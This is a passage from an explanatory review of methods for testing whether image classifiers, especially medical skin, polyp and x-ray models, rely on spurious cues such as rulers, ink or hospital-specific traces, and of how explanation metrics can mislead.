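| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |

The networks seemed to need the disc, as they should. Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the visible area slightly in the glaucoma pictures alone, and the AUC of the network trained on discs rose to 1.0. The size of the disc is not a sign of glaucoma by itself, so this network had learned a shortcut inside the correct region. A test that only hides or reveals the disc could not have found this shortcut. But the experiment changed the size of the visible window, not the disc itself, so it is weaker evidence about networks trained on whole photographs, which have no window.

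### Reliance: adding or removing the cue

An experimenter can also change only the cue and count how many predictions change:

flip rate = predictions that change / pictures altered

Pasting a ruler into the 100 pictures without one changes all 100 of the ruler classifier's predictions and none of the lesion classifier's. Because the mole stays the same, this test gives stronger evidence of reliance than comparing different pictures, but it requires a realistic way to edit the cue.

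Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, ran this test on a skin-cancer network already on the market. They digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers to images of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. Without a bar, the network correctly classified 87.9% of the benign moles as benign. With four of the six bars, that share fell to between 0% and 43.9%. The share of melanomas it detected did not change significantly.

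Only two of the bars significantly lowered the AUC. One likely reason is that the AUC depends only on how a model ranks the pictures. If a bar raises every picture's score by about the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but many more benign moles cross the threshold for melanoma. A clinic that used the network with a fixed threshold would still get those false alarms. Researchers who add the cue to every picture should therefore report errors at the threshold in use.

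Removing a cue can also remove other things. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) is the original study of surgical ink misleading a skin-cancer network. The researchers also cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink. The network then correctly classified 97.2% of the benign moles, compared with 84.1% before anyone applied ink. Cropping must have changed something besides the ink, perhaps by enlarging the lesion or cutting out other distractions.

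Edits can leave traces that also affect the prediction. When researchers pasted instruments into pictures of the gut, for example, such traces may have contributed to the fall in accuracy. Mohammad and Younis controlled for this in a study of ship classifiers. They replaced part of a ship, such as the hull, with the same part from a ship of another type. For comparison, they also used parts from ships of the same type, which leaves similar seams but should not change the answer.

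On average, 18% of swaps that inserted one section from another type of ship changed whether the classifier was correct. Subtracting the control reduced this to 6%, so about two-thirds of the apparent reliance came from the editing or from ordinary variation between ships. For deliberately planted cues, flip rates were higher when worst-group accuracy was lower, with a correlation of −0.94.

The ship study also shows how a model can be sensitive to a cue without predicting the class that the cue indicates. The hull accounted for about 46% of the classifier's corrected sensitivity. Yet when the hull indicated one type of ship and the structure above it another, the classifier's prediction matched the upper structure 73% of the time and the hull 4.8%. Changing the hull mostly lowered the classifier's confidence. Mohammad and Younis add that neither measure establishes whether using the hull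 is a mistake.

### Reliance: switching off a concept

In a concept bottleneck, an experimenter can leave the picture alone and set one concept's score to zero. The measure is the change in accuracy or F1:

Δ = score with the concept at zero − score with the concept as predicted

If the two example classifiers are concept bottleneck models, switching off the "ruler" concept leaves the lesion classifier at 90% accuracy and lowers the ruler classifier to 50%. The test takes little compute and needs no edited pictures.

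Ji, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models*, used it on a model that sorts colon polyps into three types. The model has 62 concepts from standard clinical classifications, such as "mucus cap" and "irregular margins". No expert had labelled the concepts, so the researchers trained the model to keep its concept scores close to those from BiomedCLIP, a network that matches medical pictures with text. They then switched off one concept at a time on all 508 pictures and measured F1 averaged over the three types.

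F1 started at 93.79%, and the changes ranged from −0.80 to +0.40 points. The largest drops came from "necrotic or darkened tissue areas" (−0.80), "regular vascular network" (−0.77) and "spontaneous bleeding" (−0.77). A drop of 0.8 points corresponds to roughly four pictures out of 508. The largest drop had a standard deviation of 0.75 points across the five parts of the data. None of the ten largest drops differs significantly from zero by a standard t-test, so the order of the concepts means little.

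Ji and colleagues call their test a functional probe rather than a causal test, because setting a concept's score to zero gives the classifier a combination of scores unlike those it learned from. A score of zero also does not necessarily mean that the concept is absent. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the same point about language models, where zero is an arbitrary value for an internal component rather than a neutral one.

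Suppose a concept's score is 0.4 for every picture and its weight is 10. The concept adds 4 points to every total, and the model subtracts a constant 4 to compensate. The concept carries no information, yet setting its score to zero lowers every total by 4 and could change many predictions. Replacing the score with its average, a common alternative, changes nothing. A large drop after zeroing can therefore result from the choice of replacement value.

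A small drop is just as hard to interpret, because other concepts may supply the same information. For example, a version of the ruler classifier could use two concepts, "ruler" and "printed numbers", which always appear together. Each scores 1 if present and 0 if not, and the model predicts melanoma if the sum is above 0.5.

| Switched off | Sum with a ruler | Sum without | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
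| Nothing | 2 | 0 | 90% |
| "Ruler" | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| "Printed numbers" | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Both concepts look irrelevant when tested one at a time, even though the model relies only on these two. The polyp model's list has similarly overlapping concepts, such as "spontaneous bleeding from the lesion" and "friable tissue that bleeds on contact".

Ji and colleagues interpret the small changes as a sign that the model combines many features, as specialists do. They may be right, but a spurious cue that had leaked into many of the scores would also produce small changes. Their data may contain such a cue, because the original pictures of one polyp type, sessile serrated lesions, measured 1,280 by 720 pixels, and all the others measured 1,920 by 1,080. The researchers resized everything to the same dimensions, but differences in sharpness or equipment could remain. Switching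 off concepts one at a time would not reveal whether the model used those differences.

Switching off several concepts together is more informative than switching off one. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) removes concepts cumulatively, starting with the largest weights, starting with the smallest, or in random order. Accuracy fell soonest when the concepts with the largest weights were removed first, which is good evidence that the model used them. The natural way to test a suspected cue is to switch off every concept that might carry it.

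The model's design can also affect the result. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) notes that a model should respond less to changes in its concepts if it bypasses them. Models with a side channel have such a bypass, but the polyp classifier does not. In models that combine concepts through attention, setting a concept to zero is different from deleting it. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) shows that the zeroed concept still takes a share of the attention, and that the change rescales the weights of all the others.

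### Plausibility: comparing an explanation with an expert's mask

The remaining tests judge an explanation, usually a heatmap. For plausibility, an expert outlines the region that should matter, and the researcher calculates how much of the heatmap falls inside it. The importance mass is

IM = importance inside the outline / total importance

Other measures of agreement use only the brightest part of the heatmap. If an expert's outline covers 20 squares of a grid and the heatmap highlights 25, of which 15 are inside the outline, the two regions together cover 30 squares. Their intersection over union is 15/30, or 0.5. The Pointing Game checks only whether the most important pixel lies inside the outline.

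None of these calculations uses the model's output, so they cannot distinguish a bad explanation from an accurate explanation of a bad model. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, showed this on handwritten digits with a model so simple that its exact workings could serve as the explanation. They changed the weights so that the top-left pixel contributed most to every class. Because the pixel raised every class's score equally, no prediction changed and accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The Pointing Game score fell from 100% to 0%, although the explanation was exact both times.

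### Fidelity: covering what the explanation marks as important

A fidelity test covers parts of the picture in the order given by the explanation. If the heatmap is right, covering the most important parts should change the prediction quickly, and covering the least important should not. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* uses the Decaying Degradation Score:

DDS = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³

Here n is the number of steps. Mᵢ is 1 if the model still gives its original answer after the i most important parts are covered, and 0 otherwise. Lᵢ is the same for the i least important parts. The cubed factor gives early steps more weight.

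The example picture shows an irregular melanoma and a ruler. It is divided into four parts, so the factors are 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02. Both example classifiers predict melanoma. The table gives each part's importance in three heatmaps.

| Classifier and heatmap | Lesion | Ruler | Skin | Corners | Importance mass | DDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion classifier, accurate | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 80% | 1.55 |
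| Ruler classifier, accurate | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 10% | 1.55 |
| Ruler classifier, misleading | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 80% | −1.55 |

In the second row, covering the ruler first changes the answer immediately, so every M is 0. Covering the least important parts first leaves the answer unchanged for three steps, so L is 1, 1, 1 and 0. The sum is 1 + 0.42 + 0.13 = 1.55. In the third row, the two sequences are swapped.

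The ruler classifier's accurate heatmap gets the top fidelity score and a very low plausibility score, and a user needs this combination to discover the problem. High fidelity therefore does not mean that a model relies on the right cues. The misleading heatmap would pass a plausibility test as easily as the lesion classifier's heatmap.

Fidelity tests are less reliable on real networks, because covering pixels produces pictures unlike those the network was trained on. Wang and Wang covered pixels of everyday photographs either in the order given by Grad-CAM heatmaps or at random. At first, the network's score for the correct class fell faster with random covering, so by this test a random heatmap would be the better explanation. Scattered covered pixels seem to disrupt a network more than one solid patch of the same total size. The result also depends on whether the experimenter fills the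 covered areas with black, noise or an average colour, and Wang and Wang argue that no filling is truly neutral.

### Which tests papers on concept edits report

Most of the editing studies described so far report how the model behaves. Yan et al. and Stammer et al. used shifted test sets, while Enouen and Galhotra relied mainly on worst-group accuracy. Mohammad and Younis found that worst-group accuracy is also the standard measure in the wider literature on removing spurious cues.

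Direct tests of reliance are less common, but several studies include them. Nauta and colleagues pasted coloured patches beside malignant lesions, and Dreyer and colleagues inserted timestamps and other cues into their test pictures. Many papers also show a list of concepts or a heatmap that looks more sensible after the edit, which is evidence that the explanation is plausible. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that in related work on training models with explanations, most papers judge explanations mainly by plausibility and fewer test fidelity.

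Fidelity tests are also rare in papers on concept bottlenecks, perhaps because the weights are exactly what the model's last step uses. But the weights don't show what other information has leaked into the concept scores.

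## Why can a model pass these tests and still rely on the wrong cue?

Developers can train a model to give the explanations a person wants to see. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel) tests whether such training also changes what the model relies on. The study guided pixel-based explanations rather than concept-based ones, so only some of its lessons apply to concept edits.

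### Clothes on photographic backgrounds

They pasted pictures of clothing, shoes and bags onto photographs and trained models to recognise the ten kinds of item. Each of three versions of the dataset had a different cue to the class: a coloured square in the top left corner, the type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. The cue matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

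The researchers had built the pictures themselves, so they knew the exact outline of every item. They used these outlines in four training objectives that Ying, Hase and Bansal had developed in *VisFIS* (2022) for models that answer questions about pictures. A fifth version combined all four.

| Objective | What it rewards during training |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The right answer when only the item is visible |
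| Uncertainty | Equal probabilities for all classes when the item is covered |
| Invariance | A heatmap with no importance outside the item |
| Alignment | A heatmap that matches the item's outline |

Sufficiency and uncertainty change the pictures that the model learns from, while invariance and alignment act on its explanation. Suppose a heatmap gives 0.5 of its importance to the item, 0.3 to the coloured square and 0.1 to each of two other areas. The invariance loss is the importance outside the item, which is 0.5. The alignment loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the heatmap and the outline, which is 1 − 0.5/0.6 = 0.17. Both losses reach zero when all the importance lies on the item, but neither measures how much removing the square would change the prediction.

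The researchers then measured reliance by foreground preference, plausibility by importance mass, fidelity by the Decaying Degradation Score, and accuracy on pictures with randomly assigned cues.

### Different training improved different measures

Training on the item alone raised accuracy under distribution shift by up to 4.8 points on average, and the models also relied more on the item. The two objectives that constrain explanations raised plausibility by up to 14 points on average, but they raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

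Sufficiency worked best against the coloured square and backgrounds strongly linked to the class. It worked less well against the tint, which stays on the item when everything else is covered. In the dataset without a planted cue, no objective helped much.

The reported accuracy gains are probably somewhat overstated. For each objective, the researchers tried five strengths, picked the one with the highest accuracy on the shifted test set, and reported the gain on that same set. A clinic would rarely have such a set for choosing the strength.

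Fidelity did not track accuracy or plausibility. With the strongest background cue, for example, sufficiency improved both accuracy under shift and reliance on the item, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods tested.

The plausibility gains also depended on the explanation method. The training had used input gradients, and the gains were clearest for the three methods based on gradients. They were weaker and less consistent for the other three, which cover parts of the picture and measure how the output changes. If the models had fully switched to relying on the item, all six methods would probably show it.

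Earlier research gave similar warnings. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained models with masks from human experts. The masks improved accuracy under shift, but how far the heatmaps moved towards the marked features was not strongly related to how well the models generalised. Ying and colleagues cite work in which guiding explanations raised accuracy even when the guidance was random. Such a gain can't come from the annotators' knowledge, so experiments with human masks should compare them with random masks.

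Guiding a model's explanations can still be useful. VisFIS improved accuracy on both ordinary and shifted data, and Dembinsky and colleagues accept that constraints on explanations can help when the target explanation has a physical basis. In their example, a model locates the tips of cracks, and its target explanations came from the stress field around the crack.

### Three measures improved and fidelity fell

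In one case, the combined objective seemed to succeed with a ResNet-18 when the coloured square matched the class in 95% of the training pictures. After guided training, accuracy under shift rose, and the network did better with only the item visible and worse with only the square. Its heatmaps also moved substantially towards the item, but fidelity decreased across the explanation methods.

Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training changed the model's explanations more than its behaviour. The skin-lesion example from the fidelity test shows how this could happen. Suppose 100 pictures each show an irregular melanoma and a ruler. Before the edit, the ruler determines every prediction and every heatmap highlights the ruler. Afterwards, every heatmap highlights the lesion, but the ruler still determines 40 of the predictions.

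| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that depend on the lesion | 0 | 60 |
| Heatmaps that highlight the lesion | 0 | 100 |
| Average fidelity score | 1.55 | 0.31 |

An accurate heatmap scores 1.55 and a misleading one −1.55, so the average after the edit is 0.6 × 1.55 − 0.4 × 1.55 = 0.31. The edited model is better, but its heatmaps no longer show the ruler's influence in the 40 cases where it still matters. A fall in fidelity after an edit therefore doesn't prove that the edit failed, but it is a reason to test directly how much the model still relies on the old cue.

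The fidelity score could also have fallen because the combined training changed how the network responds to replaced pixels. Part of that training used pictures with the background replaced by a plain average colour, and the main fidelity test replaced pixels in the same way. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because a second version of the test, which added noise instead, gave similar overall conclusions.

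### What carries over to concept edits

Yan and colleagues' rule against dark corners works much like a penalty on a heatmap, so the same caution applies to their edited model's explanations. But their accuracy gain was much larger, at more than 22 points. The datasets differ too much for a direct comparison, but a concept score has an advantage over pixels because it represents the cue as one number. If that number's weight is zero, it can't affect the diagnosis. The remaining risk is mostly leakage, where the other scores carry information about the cue. Dembinsky and colleagues cite Havasi and colleagues' work on leakage as a case where constraining the visible explanation does not confine the model to the intended evidence.

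The advantage of changing the training data probably also carries over, since reweighting the pictures helped far more than deleting concepts in Enouen and Galhotra's experiments with post-hoc bottlenecks. The weak results for tints may carry over least, because a concept can represent a colour even when the colour occupies the same pixels as the object. These predictions are inferences, because the editing studies described earlier don't appear to report all four measures for the same edit.

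### Optimising the measure

Dembinsky and colleagues explain their results with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise it. Agreement with a human outline may be a reasonable sign of good reasons in an ordinary model, but it is a much weaker sign when training rewarded that agreement.

Fidelity measures can be optimised too, as Zhou and Shah (2022) showed in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. One such measure for text, comprehensiveness, deletes the words of a sentence in the order of importance that an explanation gives them:

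κ = (1/(L + 1)) Σₗ [f(x) − f(xₗ)]

Here L is the number of words, f(x) is the model's score for the full sentence, and f(xₗ) is its score after removing the l words that the explanation ranks highest, with l running from 0 to L. Suppose a model gives "superb film" a positive score of 0.90, "film" alone 0.40, "superb" alone 0.88 and an empty text 0.50. An explanation that ranks "superb" first gets (0 + 0.50 + 0.40)/3 = 0.30, and one that ranks "film" first gets 0.14.

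A program can try different orders for removing words and keep the one with the best score. The sentences averaged 19 words, and 19 words can be ordered in more than 10¹⁷ ways, so Zhou and Shah used a search that extends only the most promising partial orders. They optimised comprehensiveness together with a companion measure that adds the words back. The search achieved a combined score of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for LIME, the best of the established methods they tried.

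The researchers raised Goodhart's law as an objection to their own method, but their tests largely answered it. The optimised explanations also did well on most other fidelity measures, and they found words that the researchers had planted about as well as established methods did. This makes sense because a fidelity score, unlike a plausibility score, includes the model's output, so an explanation usually has to follow the model's behaviour to score well. However, random explanations beat all the real ones on one fidelity measure, which checks whether the model's score rises steadily as more important words are added.

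Zhou and Shah point out that a model being tested for accuracy doesn't have access to the correct labels, whereas an explanation method has access to everything used to compute its fidelity score. A shifted test set can offer the same protection as hidden labels, but only if developers don't use it to choose the edit.

People also optimise a model's agreement with another model. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build a concept bottleneck without annotated concepts. An ordinary classifier acts as the teacher, and a sparse autoencoder supplies a large pool of possible concepts. Each round adds the concept that best accounts for the disagreement in the cases where the bottleneck and the teacher disagree most. On a set of skin lesions with seven diagnoses, the finished bottleneck came within two points of the teacher's accuracy.

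The researchers warn that if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck will reproduce it, and copying the shortcut would improve its score on a test of agreement with the teacher. They expect a small set of concepts to make shortcuts easier to spot, but the skin-lesion model needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its own full accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%, which is a lot for a dermatologist to check.

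### Combinations that no test set contains

A test for reliance on rulers can't detect reliance on a cue that nobody has suspected. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* gives an example from everyday photographs. Its classifier used a network that places pictures and words in the same space. Each class started at the position of its name and moved during training. A search for concepts that were close to a class's final position but unrelated to any class found that "fire truck" had moved towards "firemen".

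To test this, the researchers generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. The classifier recognised every peafowl in the first set but only 5.3% in the second, where it labelled 93.4% of the pictures "fire truck". The firemen may have made some of the birds less prominent, but that would not explain why nearly all the wrong labels were "fire truck".

An ordinary test set is unlikely to contain a picture of a peafowl surrounded by firemen. Worst-group accuracy then includes no group of such pictures, so a model could score perfectly in every group and still make this mistake. The search can also miss cues, because it considers only concepts that appear in captions of the training pictures. For example, a subtle difference between two dermatoscopes would probably not appear in any caption.

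### Removing one cue can expose another

When a model can no longer use one cue, further training may lead it to rely on another. One bird classifier, for example, switched from branches to the sea. The review *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that researchers usually judge a correction by the model's accuracy on data without the shortcut. This test shows whether the old cue still matters, but it can miss a new cue that predicts the correct label in the same test pictures.

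Errors can also increase without any new cue. *Peel, Don't Whack* analyses a simple model that adds up evidence from the object and several shortcuts. In an invented skin example, the lesion adds 2 points towards the right diagnosis. A ruler adds 1.5 points when it points to that diagnosis and subtracts 1.5 when it misleads, and dark corners add or subtract 2.5 in the same way. The diagnosis is correct if the total is above zero.

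| Pictures | Both cues used | Ruler removed | Corners removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree | 6 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Only the ruler misleads | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the corners mislead | 1 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Both mislead | −2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing the ruler causes new errors in the third row because the ruler had been compensating for the misleading corners. In this simple model, removing a cue can never lower worst-group accuracy, so a report that gives only that figure would not show the new errors.

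The same thing happened with real bird photographs that had two cues, the background and a watermark. Training that made the background uninformative raised worst-group accuracy but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Training that made the watermark uninformative also raised worst-group accuracy, but it lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading.

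A flip test can also miss cues when a model relies on several at once. In an experiment with eight planted cues, changing one rarely altered the answer because the other seven together outweighed it. The flip test found no cues in three of five runs. Measuring the change in the model's score, rather than in its answer, found all eight.

### Cues without a location

Tests that use masks, crops or pasted patches rely on the cue being in a specific part of the image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) studied information that isn't confined to one part. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally believe to be impossible. The networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest and other x-rays from outside the training collections.

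The researchers tried to find where in the image the information was. Removing any one of nine squares of a chest x-ray made little difference, and in most cases a single square performed almost as well as the whole image. When they covered the regions that heatmaps marked as important, the AUC was still at least 0.67. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, so body size did not explain the result.

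These networks were trained to predict race, so the results don't show that a network trained to find pneumonia uses it. But they show that cropping or masking the images would not prevent a network from using race. Testing the network on the lungs alone would not rule this out, because the lungs also carry information about race.

Hospitals' stains and scanners leave similarly diffuse traces in tissue images. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) used slides from pairs of hospitals and gradually strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data, while keeping the two unlinked in the test data. Accuracy generally fell as the link strengthened. They then applied ComBat, a standard correction that estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches the network's features and reverses those changes.

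The score averages accuracy over all strengths of the link. With ComBat, it fell in 34 of 48 combinations of network, method and dataset, including 10 of the 12 for skin tumours. The average change was small, at −0.63 points. Because the score mixes general accuracy with robustness, the falls don't necessarily mean that the models relied more on the hospital. ComBat may also have removed some information about the disease.

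### Models that differ only on new data

Even a complete set of tests on the available pictures may not show which rule a model has learned. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained ten models to detect eye disease caused by diabetes. The models differed only in the random numbers used at the start of their final training stage. They performed similarly on pictures from the four types of camera used in training, but their AUCs varied more on a fifth type. The test set for the fifth type was smaller, but that alone is unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities on the familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed on the new camera.

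An experiment with text measured reliance on a cue more directly. Researchers trained a hundred language models to judge how similar two sentences are, and all of them scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test. The researchers then checked whether each model rated professions with more women as closer to "a woman". The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models, and the test scores barely predicted which models had learned the stereotype.

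Concept bottleneck models can also reach nearly the same accuracy while using different concepts. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained ten such models in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*. One gave "jungle" a high weight when recognising deer, and another relied on it less. On skin lesions, a combined list of each model's ten most important concepts contained 57 different concepts, compared with 36 for models that differed only in their random starts.

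This variety lets a user choose a model that avoids a suspect concept without retraining. Feng and colleagues warn that it also allows cherry-picking, since a developer could train many models and present the one with the most sensible list. They suggest fixing the selection criteria in advance or reporting all the models.

More tests of the same kind cannot always show whether a model relies on the wrong cue. *Peel, Don't Whack* points out that two causal accounts can produce exactly the same data and still differ on every group in which a cue misleads. Telling them apart requires changing the cue, collecting pictures from elsewhere or knowing how the data arose.

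### Showing that an edited model is safer

A clinic can replace a model with a better one without proof that the new model is right in every respect. An edit can also help without removing every spurious cue. In the table of rulers and corners, removing only the corners gives the right diagnosis in all four rows, because the lesion's 2 points outweigh the ruler's 1.5.

Developers need evidence that an edited model is safer than the old one, and they should start by stating precisely what should improve. D'Amour and colleagues call this statement a contract, a description of expected behaviour that a test could prove false. For example, adding a ruler to a picture should change no more than 3% of diagnoses. Developers should write the contract before the edit, then test the old and new models on the same pictures, using none that helped them choose the edit.

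They should also report results for every combination of diagnosis and known cues, as *Peel, Don't Whack* recommends, together with the number of patients in each. Removing the ruler in the example helps some patients and harms others, so whether the clinic becomes safer depends on how common each kind of picture is. It also depends on the kind of error, since an edit can reduce missed melanomas but cause more false alarms, as the edit for dark corners did.

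Under some conditions, tests with altered pictures can put an upper limit on errors. If a model is right about a picture and its answer stays the same when someone changes only the cue, it is right about the altered picture too. *Peel, Don't Whack* turns this into a formula, which for one type of alteration is

error ≤ e + s₁ + (c + s₂)/(1 − d)

Here e is the error rate on ordinary pictures, and c is the share of predictions that change when the cue is altered. Some alterations are faulty, for example when a pasted ruler hides part of the lesion, so d is a cautious estimate of their share, based on a check by hand. The terms s₁ and s₂ allow for random variation in the samples.

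With 5,000 pictures for each measurement and 95% confidence, s₁ and s₂ are about 2 points each. If e is 10%, c is 3% and d is 5%, the limit is 10 + 2 + 5/0.95 = 17.3%. If the old model's error on the altered pictures is reliably higher than that, the edited model is better on them.

The limit is cautious. In the bird experiment, it was 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%. It covers only the cues that someone altered, one at a time, and it doesn't apply to a clinic where the link between cue and diagnosis is reversed. It assumes that the pictures with valid alterations are typical of the rest.

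Checking alterations by hand matters even more when developers use them for training. In the same bird experiment, the researchers trained a model on pictures with changed backgrounds. When they spoiled 5% of the changes by swapping in a bird of the other class and keeping the old label, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

Models that differ only in their random seed can behave differently on a new camera, so developers who retrain should repeat the edit several times and test the exact version the clinic will use. The test pictures should come from that clinic's own equipment and patients. If the clinic later buys a different dermatoscope, someone has to repeat the comparison.
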